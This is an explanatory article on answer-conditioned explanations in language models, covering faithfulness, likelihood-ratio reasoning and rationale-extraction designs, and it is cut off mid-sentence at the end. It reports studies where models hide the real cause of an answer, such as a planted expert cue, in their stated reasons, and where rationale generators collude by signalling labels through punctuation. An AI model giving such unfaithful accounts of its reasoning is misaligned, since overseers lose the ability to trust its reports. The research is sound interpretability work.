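# Answer-Conditioned Explanations and the Risk of Reasoning Built Backward from Its Conclusion

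## What is an answer-conditioned explanation?

An answer-conditioned explanation is one that a system writes, selects or scores with a particular answer already in its input. For example, a fact-checking program might label a claim false and then write a paragraph on why it is false. Another program might draft a case for "true" and a case for "false" and then compare the drafts. Readers often want to know why the program decided as it did, but because the answer came before the explanation, the explanation may report what led to the answer or may only defend it.

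### Writing with and without the answer in view

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Reasoning and answer therefore form one sequence in which each token is conditioned on everything before it. *CausalFlip* (2026), a test of causal judgement in language models, formalises the process this way. An explanation is answer-conditioned if the answer appears anywhere in the text before it. The mechanism is the same whether a person typed the answer or the model produced it.

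Write $Q$ for the question, $R$ for the reasoning and $A$ for the answer. Reasoning that a model writes from the question alone is a draw from $P(R \mid Q)$. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) breaks this into one factor for each step $r_i$, given the steps before it:

$$P(R \mid Q) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid r_{<i}, Q)$$

If the answer comes before the reasoning, every factor takes on one more condition and the draw is from $P(R \mid Q, A)$.

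*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes, for example, the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck". The task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The official label is entailment, but one could easily argue for neutral, since people can lean over things without touching them.

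Elementary probability connects the two distributions:

$$P(R \mid Q, A) = P(R \mid Q)\,\frac{P(A \mid Q, R)}{P(A \mid Q)}$$

Suppose a model that reasons before answering ends on entailment in 80 of 100 runs and on neutral in the other 20, and that each piece of reasoning always leads to the same label. Fixing the label at entailment excludes the reasoning that leads to neutral and makes each remaining text 1.25 times as probable. Fixing it at neutral makes each text that leads there five times as probable. Fixing the label therefore changes the probabilities little when the model would usually have reached that label anyway, and much more when it rarely would. But this calculation describes finished runs sorted by their label. A model that is given the label in its prompt is continuing a different text, so its explanations need not follow the same proportions.

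### Four orders of work

A model that explains before it answers reads the two sentences, writes that a man who leans over a truck rests against it, and then writes "entailment". It draws the explanation $R$ from $P(R \mid Q)$ and the answer $A$ from $P(A \mid Q, R)$. The explanation helps set the probabilities of the label, and by design the label has no influence on the explanation. The question also influences the label directly, and may determine it regardless of what the explanation says. Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer, follows this order, so its explanation is not answer-conditioned, at least in principle.

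In the reverse order, the model writes "entailment" first, then "because a man who leans over a truck rests against it". The answer $A$ now comes from $P(A \mid Q)$ and the explanation $R$ from $P(R \mid Q, A)$. The only dependence between them is that of the explanation on the answer, so the explanation cannot have changed the answer, though it may still correctly describe what did. Sun (2026) writes the two orders in the same way in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and calls them explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain.

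Some systems write an explanation for every candidate answer before choosing one. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) does this for this kind of sentence pair. For entailment, the system writes that leaning means resting against the truck; for neutral, that a man can lean over a truck without touching it; and for contradiction, a strained argument about keeping clear of the paint. It then compares the three explanations and picks a label. Each explanation depends on its candidate answer, and the decision depends on all three explanations. The explanations are therefore answer-conditioned even though they are written before the system chooses an answer.

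In the remaining order, the final answer is chosen using a verifier, a model that scores finished solutions. A language model might work through the truck example eight times, reasoning before it answers each time, with six solutions ending in entailment and two in neutral. The verifier reads each solution together with its answer and scores it. If a neutral solution gets the top score, the system returns "neutral", even though most solutions ended in entailment. Within each solution, the reasoning influences the answer, and the whole solution then influences the final choice through its score. That choice determines which explanation the user sees but doesn't change its text, which was complete before scoring began.

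In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models judge whether pieces of hardware code met their specifications, by default giving the verdict before the reason. For three models that tend to answer briefly, Mahmud moved the reason before the verdict and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose by 8 points on average. Telling the same models to trace the logic step by step, but after the verdict, tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by about a point. With both changes, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. These three models had gained the most from the combined change, and models that already reason at length changed little, so the 8-point gain does not apply to models in general. In 15 of the verdict-first responses, the model's explanation reached the opposite conclusion from the verdict it had already given, and the verdict stayed unchanged.

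When a model explains before it answers, mistakes in the explanation can also carry over into the answer. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system for choosing among statements that did better when it answered before explaining. The stated reason for this order was to keep the model's reasoning about a wrong option from influencing its choice. For the larger of two models, the switch changed 39 of 500 predictions, correcting 29 errors and introducing 8.

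### Right, convincing, faithful

Someone who reads "entailment, because a man who leans over a truck rests against it" may take the sentence to support any of three claims: that entailment is the right label, that the explanation is convincing, or that this reason produced the label. The third claim can be false even when the first two are true. Camburu and colleagues cite a finding that a network that sees only the hypothesis, without the premise, gets 67% of labels right, because certain words tend to go with certain labels. A system that relied on such cues could still output the right label and the persuasive sentence about leaning, without having used the leaning to choose the label.

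The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the program reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also hold that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something.

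*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts these definitions of faithfulness and plausibility, along with the idea of degrees. Sun also distinguishes both properties from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

An explanation can be good evidence that an answer is right without showing why the model gave it, so usefulness does not establish faithfulness, though the two are especially easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight is a false report of what the model used.

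A convincing explanation doesn't necessarily help people spot a wrong answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. Each student made eight judgements in each condition, so the difference is about four judgements in 152, which is better evidence that the justifications didn't help than that they did harm. Stronger evidence comes from a training experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, with other language models as the judges. When the judges had accepted a wrong answer without seeing its justification, adding the justification led them to catch the error 71.7% of the time before the model was trained on preferences between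 responses, and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training made the bad justifications more fluent.

Mahmud had two language models audit all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, with a third model to break ties and a human check on the doubtful cases. Of these verdicts, 94% named the real defect. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 41%. This kind of audit can establish whether the defect is in the code, but not whether it led the model to say "buggy". A model that flags nearly everything might have said so regardless.

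### "Reasoning" and "rationalization"

Researchers built systems in both of the simpler orders before these terms had settled. Camburu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write explanations for a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs and trained two kinds of model on the result. In PredictAndExplain, a classifier picks the label, and a text generator then writes an explanation that starts from the label as its first word. In ExplainThenPredict, one network writes an explanation from the sentence pair and a separate network predicts the label from that explanation alone, so the sentence pair can affect the label only through the explanation.

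PredictAndExplain labelled more test pairs correctly (83.96%, against 81.71% for the better version of ExplainThenPredict), but its explanations were correct less often. Among the first 100 test pairs, counting only those with a correct label, 34.68% of PredictAndExplain's explanations were correct, against 64.27% of ExplainThenPredict's. Camburu and colleagues concluded that ExplainThenPredict's correct labels can be trusted more to be correct for the right reasons.

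A year later, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave the two orders the names still in use, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In the setting they called "reasoning", the prompt contained the question and the choices and ended with "commonsense says". In "rationalization", the prompt also contained the answer, followed by "because". Giving the "reasoning" texts to a classifier raised its accuracy on development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, but brought no gain on a harder version of the test with five choices instead of three. The researchers held that text conditioned on the predicted label does not count as commonsense reasoning, even if it makes a model easier to understand.

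That judgement is about how a text was produced, and the wording often doesn't reveal this. Rajani and colleagues found that the two settings often produced identical sentences, or sentences that differed only in word order or the choice they named. In either setting, people who saw only the explanation could work out the answer 42% of the time. This similarity is expected when a model would have reached the same answer anyway. A "rationalization" played no part in producing the label, because it was written afterwards, but it may still correctly describe what did.

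The human explanations in both projects were answer-conditioned. Camburu and colleagues showed their crowdworkers the label, and Rajani and colleagues showed theirs the correct choice. A model trained on such explanations learns to imitate people who already knew the answer, even if it explains before answering.

### Explaining first, deciding first

Kumar and Talukdar object to ExplainThenPredict on closely related grounds. A network that has to write the explanation of the correct label must first determine which label is correct. Explanations also differ so much in form from label to label that a classifier given only a human explanation correctly predicted the label 96.83% of the time. The second network may therefore only recognise a decision the first has already made, and on this view an explanation can be post hoc even when the system produces it before the label.

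A diffusion language model can settle its answer before it writes the justification that precedes it on the page, because it starts from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had one such model, LLaDA-8B, check 500 factual claims. Even when instructed to put the justification first, the model settled the verdict within the first few steps and filled in the justification afterwards. Delaying the verdict until 90% of the justification was filled in cut accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%. These were short justifications for two-way verdicts, and a long calculation might go differently.

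Ordinary language models produce their words in order, but Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found on several tasks that the answer can be fixed inside the model before the first word of reasoning appears. Researchers can also test whether the explanation affects the decision without looking inside the model, by changing the explanation. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced models' written reasoning with random reasoning and, separately, added a wrong suggestion to the question. If only the first change affects the answer, they call the structure a causal chain, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. If only the second does, they call it a common cause, in which the question shapes both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer.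 It is also possible that both changes affect the answer, or that neither does.

Replacing a model's own reasoning with random reasoning made no significant difference to accuracy in 14 of 30 cases, which covered five ordinary language models on six tasks each. For five models trained to reason at length before answering, it made no significant difference in 2 of 30. Some of these cases may involve real effects that were too small for the test to detect. GPT-4's accuracy on one set of 204 logic problems fell from 68.6% to 63.7%, which was not significant, while a somewhat larger fall on a set of 600 was. The contrast between two arithmetic tasks is clearer. With random reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on three-digit multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on nine-digit addition.

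## How much can an explanation prove if one could be written for any answer?

Fu and colleagues could test whether a model's reasoning affected its answer by replacing the reasoning and running the model again. A loan applicant who receives one refusal and one explanation can't do that. The applicant has only the explanation, and how strong it is as evidence depends on how often the same explanation would have appeared if it were false.

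### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and the letter gives low income as the reason. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that low income produced the refusal, and $E$ the explanation in the letter. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the explanation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

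Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a ratio: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An applicant who thinks it 50% likely that low income mattered starts with odds of 1 to 1. If the letter's writer, human or program, would blame low income in 95% of cases whether or not it mattered, the ratio is 95/95, or 1, and the applicant should stay at 50%. If the writer would blame low income in 95% of the cases where it mattered and 19% of the cases where it didn't, the ratio is 5. The odds become 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%.

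The letter is the same in both cases. A longer or more fluent letter would be no better as evidence if the writer could produce it just as easily when income had played no part, so a plausible explanation can have a ratio of 1. The applicant cannot work out the two percentages from the letter alone. Estimating them requires looking at other refusals whose causes are already known and counting how often those letters gave income as the reason.

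To create cases where the cause of an answer was known, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions stating that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

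These figures show how little an omission can prove. Suppose a model's answer depends on the expert in 65% of cases, but its explanations mention the expert in only 1.8%. Even if every mention comes in a case where the expert mattered, about 97% of the explanations in those cases leave the expert out. A reader who sees no mention should therefore lower the probability that the expert mattered only from 65% to about 64%. A mention could still be strong evidence that the expert mattered, if the model rarely credits the expert when the expert made no difference.

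Evidence with a high ratio often has to come from outside the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, this would prove little, because anyone who knows the geography could write that however the model had reached "Austin". But the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be surprising if the model had gone from Dallas to Austin without representing the state.

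### Evidence from someone who has already decided

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, imagines two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a "clever arguer", and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The arguer leaves out every sign that favours box A. A curious inquirer lists all the signs on both boxes before working out a probability. The arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so it is evidence only of which owner bid more, whereas the inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs.

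Yudkowsky argues that nothing the arguer writes above the conclusion can change how well the conclusion tracks the diamond's location. Likewise, if a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, explaining them afterward won't change that number. But the explanations might help a reader tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose the model makes a convincing case for 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 60 answers with a convincing case, 75% are right, while only 5 of the other 40 are. The explanations help only because the model sometimes fails to make a convincing case, and fails more often when the answer is wrong. If it could write an equally convincing case for any answer, an answer with a convincing case would have only a 50% chance of being right.

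The arguer's signs are filtered evidence, meaning evidence that someone selected because it supports a conclusion. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky considers a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

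If the speaker decided in advance to report those three flips, each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads, so the ratio is $2^3 = 8$ and the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%. If the speaker's rule is to name every head, the report also means that the other seven flips were tails, so the ratio is $2^3/2^7$, or 1/16, and the probability is 6%. If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the listener learns only that there were at least three. That happens 99.7% of the time with a coin that favours heads and 70.1% of the time with the other coin, so the ratio is 1.42 and the probability is 59%.

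Suppose one bank decides in advance that its letters will always report an applicant's income, debts and payment history, while another searches each applicant's file for any three facts that count against the loan. All of the facts in both letters may be true, but those in the second are much weaker evidence against the loan because the bank could nearly always find three.

### When a one-sided case still informs

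Yudkowsky warns against using this argument to dismiss anything unwelcome. Even if the arguer works for the owner of box B, the blue stamp is real and still counts as evidence, as long as the arguer cannot lie. In the discussion below the essay on filtered evidence, Yudkowsky also notes that a listener's confidence in box B should rise as the arguer adds points, then drop when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows there are no more.

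Economists call this situation a persuasion game. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) defines persuasion games as games in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence buyers, so a seller can keep quiet but can't make things up. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each published a well-known result that a seller's silence can reveal everything the seller is withholding. Suppose that goods have a quality from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and that a buyer pays whatever quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay 5.5, so sellers with goods of quality 6 or more would do better to prove it. Silence would then mean a quality between 1 and 5, worth 3 on average, so sellers at 4 and 5 would prove theirs too. This continues until only sellers of the worst goods keep quiet, and the buyer can infer the quality from their silence.

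*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that the result depends on a buyer who can adjust the price finely. Suppose instead that the buyer can only buy or decline at a set price, and buys if the expected quality is at least 5. All ten kinds of seller can now stay silent, because the average quality is 5.5 and the buyer will buy anyway. The sellers with the best goods gain nothing by proving their quality. Someone who can only accept or reject a model's answer is in much the same position as this buyer, since a writer whose case is already good enough has no reason to add more.

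Readers also have to be suspicious enough of what an explanation leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found in laboratory games that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who read a single explanation and never learn what it left out get no such feedback.

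A rival can supply facts that one side leaves out. Yudkowsky observes that courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that a decision maker who reasons strategically, and who knows the relevant variables and what each party wants, may not need competing parties at all. For a less informed or less sophisticated decision maker, competition is not enough in general, though it can help a good deal when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Yudkowsky adds that many real questions have more than two sides, so two opposed arguers may both leave out something important.

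These conditions mainly help to judge whether the answer is right, which here means whether the bank should have refused the loan. The applicant can check that the income in the letter matches the file, and someone arguing for the loan can point out that the applicant has large savings. But the income was low whether or not the program used it, and the person arguing for the loan, who has read the same file, knows no more about what the program did. Checking the facts can rule out some explanations, such as low income when the applicant's income was high and the program had the correct figure. It cannot show which of two facts the program used if both are in the file and both count against the loan.

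### Two routes to one refusal

Suppose the bank's program decides in one of two ways, chosen at random. It either compares the applicant's income with the repayments or looks up how often people in the applicant's postcode have failed to repay. Running it 1,000 times on the same application gives the following results.

| Route | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 540 | 60 | 600 |
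| Postcode | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Someone who knows these figures would give the income route a 60% probability before seeing the decision. Seeing a refusal raises that to 540/740, or 73%, so the answer alone is some evidence of how the program reached it.

Now suppose the writer of the letters knows the figures and sees each application and decision, but not which route the program took. The writer can do no better than to blame income for every refusal, and will then be wrong in 200 of the 740 letters, or 27%.

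Another writer might try to be more representative by drawing the reason at random in the true proportions, blaming income 73% of the time and the postcode 27% of the time. This writer names the right route in 73% of the 540 income refusals and 27% of the 200 postcode refusals, which makes about 448 correct letters out of 740, or 61%:

$$0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61$$

The random writer is wrong about more individual refusals, but this writer's letters as a whole show more accurately how the bank makes decisions. On average, 540 of them give income as the reason and 200 give the postcode, so someone who read them all would learn how often the program uses each route. Someone who read only the first writer's letters would never learn that postcodes matter. Similarly, when a system samples reasoning for a known answer in order to train on it, the samples can get the proportions right and still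 be wrong about individual runs.

An applicant who knows the figures learns nothing more from their own letter about whether the program used income or the postcode. The random writer cites income in 73% of letters when the program used income and in 73% when it used the postcode, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The applicant should put the probability that the program used income at 73% both before and after reading the letter, whichever reason it gives.

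### Why the question and answer are not enough

The same is true whatever the figures are. Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer, $E$ the explanation and $Z$ what happened inside the system during this particular run. If the writer works only from the question and answer, perhaps with some randomness of its own, then the probability of each explanation is the same whatever $Z$ was:

$$P(E \mid Q, A, Z) = P(E \mid Q, A)$$

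By Bayes' rule,

$$P(Z \mid Q, A, E) = P(Z \mid Q, A)\,\frac{P(E \mid Q, A, Z)}{P(E \mid Q, A)} = P(Z \mid Q, A)$$

The fraction in the middle is 1, so the explanation doesn't change the probabilities for $Z$. In statistical terms, the explanation is independent of the run, given the question and the answer. It therefore can't help a reader tell apart two runs with the same question and answer, however intelligent the writer is and however much it knows about the system in general.

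The equations assume we know how often the system takes each route to each answer. Most readers don't know this, but can learn about it from a writer who does. Suppose an applicant isn't sure whether the bank's program considers income at all. A letter that gives income as the reason for the refusal could then have a ratio of 5, even if its writer has never seen the record of a single run, because the writer knows which program the bank uses and would rarely cite income if that program ignored it. This can change the applicant's beliefs about the refusal considerably. But the applicant learns only how the program usually works, and could learn no more about this run from a second letter by the same writer than from knowing exactly how often the program takes each route to each answer.

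Explanations can also correlate with what happened in the runs when they depend only on the answers. Suppose a writer blames income for every refusal and credits the postcode for every approval. These explanations are right in 740 of the 1,000 runs, compared with 600 for a writer who always names income, and they correlate with the routes. But among the refusals alone, the writer gives the same explanation every time, so the correlation disappears. Testing whether a writer knows what happened in a run therefore requires comparing runs that ended in the same answer.

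Some researchers have treated dependence on the answer as a sign of faithfulness. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) holds that a faithful explanation should be "strongly conditioned on the label". The paper therefore adds a term to the training objective that makes the explainer as uncertain as possible about what to write when the label is hidden. This discourages the explainer from writing the same text for every label, which would be a defect. But it strengthens the link between $E$ and $A$ without creating one between $E$ and $Z$. Both of the bank's writers could meet this requirement perfectly without knowing which route the program took.

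### Access to the run

The argument fails if the writer has some information about $Z$ besides the question and the answer. Suppose the bank keeps a log that records the route correctly 90% of the time, and the writer copies the reason from it. A refusal letter that gives income as the reason is then nine times as likely if the program used income as it is if the program used the postcode. The letter raises the odds that the program used income from 2.7:1 to 24.3:1, so the applicant can be 96% sure that it did.

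A language model that explains its own answer could have something like this log. The model computes many internal values, called activations, at each token of a text, and it can use the activations from earlier tokens when it computes the next one. If it writes "entailment" and then "because", the activations from when it settled on "entailment" are still available. They might contain information that isn't in the text, such as which words of the question led to the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model naturally stores information about its own computation, such as intermediate plans, and can learn to put it into words.

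The model doesn't need any memory between sessions to have this access. If someone gives it the same text again, it will compute the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. A different model that reads the text will compute its own activations and can only estimate the first model's. Someone with the question and the first model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) could in principle work out its activations, because the question and weights determine them, but the model computes them automatically.

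But suppose a model reasons at length before answering, and the system deletes that reasoning and then asks the model why it gave its answer. The model can no longer reread its reasoning, and because it picks its tokens partly by chance, quite different lines of reasoning could have led it to the same answer. With only the question and the answer to go on, it is in the same position as the bank's writers. It may know its own habits very well, but it cannot tell which line of reasoning it followed this time.

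Even when the activations are available, the explanation may not depend on them. As Eftekharizadeh points out, the model produces its explanation in a further computation that takes the answer as given, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses the activations that led to the answer. The model could construct a plausible story from the question and answer alone, as an outsider would. Training on human explanations does little to prevent this, since the people who wrote them, such as the crowdworkers employed by Camburu and colleagues, had no model activations to consult.

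An accurate report also does not prove that the model used its access to its internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require that a report depend on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of models that report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Their reports follow the style of the text they have written, and another model can infer the temperature just as well by reading that text.

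It is also hard to tell from the outside when a model has used its access. Eftekharizadeh notes that when an explanation leaves out the expert whose opinion changed the answer, the model may have ignored that influence while writing or drawn on it without mentioning it, and the text would look the same. Finding the expert's opinion in the activations doesn't show which happened, because the information could be there without affecting the explanation. Even if disturbing those activations changes the explanation, they may be needed for writing any fluent text. To show that the explanation depends on the expert's opinion, a researcher has to change that specific information and compare the effect with that of a similar change unrelated to the expert. Experiments on whether models use such access have had mixed results, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that it is possible for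 certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

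## How do systems gather evidence for a given answer?

A model that explains its decision afterwards may not use the information its activations contain about that decision. Some researchers have therefore built systems that must decide from the explanation. For example, one program picks five lines from a loan applicant's file, and a second program receives only those lines and decides whether to grant the loan. If the postcode isn't in the five lines, the second program can't have read it. In a conditional bottleneck, the first program picks or writes evidence for a particular candidate answer, such as "refuse", and the decision must be based only on that evidence.

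Researchers worked out the main designs between 2016 and 2020, using small networks that each learned a single task. The designs differ mainly in where the candidate answer enters the system. Newer systems built on general language models use much the same designs, though many also base the decision on other information.

### Picking words from a review

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. The generator reads a whole review and picks some of its words as the rationale. The predictor gets only those words and predicts the reviewer's rating for, say, the beer's look. For one review with five stars for look, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

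Nobody told the generator which words to pick. The two networks learned from the ratings alone, by minimising a cost:

$$\text{cost} = (\tilde{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $y$ is the real rating, $\tilde{y}$ is the predicted one, and $z_t$ is 1 if the generator picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards accurate predictions, the second keeps the rationale short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much brevity and continuity matter.

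Lei and colleagues tested the rationales on 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. When the generator picked 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance, so it had learned to find the relevant part of the review.

The design guarantees that the predictor used only the picked words, but the generator processed the whole review. The generator's rationales are not answer-conditioned in the strict sense, because its inputs include no candidate answer. It could still have inferred from the full review that the reviewer liked the beer, then picked words that would convey this to the predictor.

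### Classifying first and picking words afterwards

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, argued that a generator may pick misleading words if it doesn't know which answer it has to justify. To address this, they built an "introspective" generator. An ordinary classifier first reads the full review and labels it positive or negative. The generator then picks words using both the review and that label. As before, the predictor sees only the picked words.

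On reviews cut down to the sentences about appearance, with about eight words picked from each, accuracy rose from 81.4% with the older generator to 87.0% with the introspective one. A classifier that read all the words reached 87.1%.

But the generator and predictor are both trained for accurate prediction, and once the classifier is accurate, the generator only has to signal the classifier's label to the predictor. It could do this by picking a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Yu and colleagues themselves pointed out that giving the generator a label makes this kind of collusion worse. One reviewer called a beer "really cloudy" and said it looked "pretty gross". The introspective generator left out both phrases and picked a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no".

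Their remedy was a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label using only the words that the generator left out. Training now penalizes the generator unless the picked words predict the label better than the leftover words do, by a set margin. If the generator signals the label by picking punctuation and leaves "pretty gross" behind, the complement predictor can easily predict the label from the leftover words. With this change, the generator picked "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the same review.

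| Generator | Accuracy from picked words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the complement predictor, the words the introspective generator left behind predicted the label better than those left behind by random picking. The generator had conveyed the answer while leaving most of the evidence in the review. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy from the leftover words by about 12 points and from the picked words by less than 2. The researchers also asked people to guess the label from the leftover words alone. People were right 63.5% of the time with the older generator's leftovers and 58.0% with the full new system's, compared with about 50% for blind guessing.

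The complement predictor pushes the generator to pick most of the words that are informative about the label, but the classifier may have used different words in the first step. The classifier might have called the review negative because of a word that happens to be common in negative reviews, while the generator picked "pretty gross" because it predicts the label well. The generator receives the classifier's label, but nothing in its training compares its picks with the words the classifier used.

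### Evidence for either label

An introspective generator looks for evidence only for the label that its classifier chose. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system meant to find evidence for every label, including wrong ones, much as a shopper might want both the pros and the cons from a product review. Given a review and a candidate label, the system highlights the words that support that label.

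Training for the label "positive" involves three networks. A factual generator picks words from positive reviews, and a counterfactual generator picks words from negative ones. A discriminator sees one of the resulting excerpts and estimates the probability that it came from a positive review. The discriminator is trained to make this estimate accurate, while both generators are trained to make it as high as possible. The factual generator therefore helps the discriminator, and the counterfactual generator works against it. Training for the label "negative" is similar, with the roles of the positive and negative reviews swapped.

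If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the best possible discriminator gives an excerpt $z$ the probability

$$d(z) = \frac{p_f(z)}{p_f(z) + p_c(z)}$$

where $p_f(z)$ is how often the factual generator produces that excerpt from a positive review, and $p_c(z)$ is how often the counterfactual generator produces it from a negative one.

Suppose that each excerpt is a single word, and that "delicious" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the factual generator picks "delicious" whenever it can, the counterfactual generator can match it in at most 5% of negative reviews, because it can only pick words that appear in the review. When the excerpt is "delicious", the discriminator can assign a probability of 0.40/0.45, or 89%, to the review being positive. If the factual generator always picked a full stop instead, the counterfactual generator could do the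 same, and the probability would stay at 50%. The factual generator therefore does best by picking words that are much more common in positive reviews, and the counterfactual generator does best by picking the same words wherever they appear. Chang and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified case in which words occur independently.

In one beer review with a positive rating for appearance, the system supported "positive" with "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". It supported "negative" with "really light body like water", which describes how the beer feels in the mouth. When a reviewer doesn't criticize a beer's appearance, the system has to take its negative words from comments about something else.

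These highlights reflect the reviews more than any one model's decision. The game favours words that are more common under one label than the other, and it doesn't involve a classifier whose decisions need explaining. Two classifiers trained on the same reviews might rely on different words, but the system would highlight the same words for both.

For comparison, Chang and colleagues also trained generators to pick words that raised one fixed classifier's score for each label. On Amazon book reviews, 64.5% of the words these generators picked for the correct label fell within the matching pros or cons, compared with 68.7% for the system trained through the game. The game's highlights are therefore more plausible, but a classifier can rely on words that no reader would count as a pro or a con, and a faithful explanation would have to highlight those words.

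### Writing a case for every label

NILE, which Kumar and Talukdar built for sentence pairs like the one about the truck, generates sentences instead of picking words. It uses three copies of the early language model GPT-2, each trained only on human explanations for one label. Because the entailment copy learned only from explanations of why one sentence follows from another, it will generate such an explanation for any pair. The label determines which copy is used but never appears in that copy's input.

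Another network, the explanation processor, turns the three explanations into a score for each label, and the system picks the label with the highest score. Kumar and Talukdar trained the networks that write the explanations before the processor, so these networks, unlike the generators in the beer-review systems, could not adapt their wording to help it.

In the strictest version of NILE, the processor receives only the three explanations, which makes it a full conditional bottleneck. Kumar and Talukdar tried three ways of scoring. When the processor scored each explanation separately, its accuracy on test pairs was 84.1%. Accuracy was 85.3% when a bad explanation for entailment could also count in favour of contradiction, and vice versa. For example, an entailment explanation that says "a dog is a cat" suggests that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Accuracy reached 88.1% when the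 processor took all three explanations as one text.

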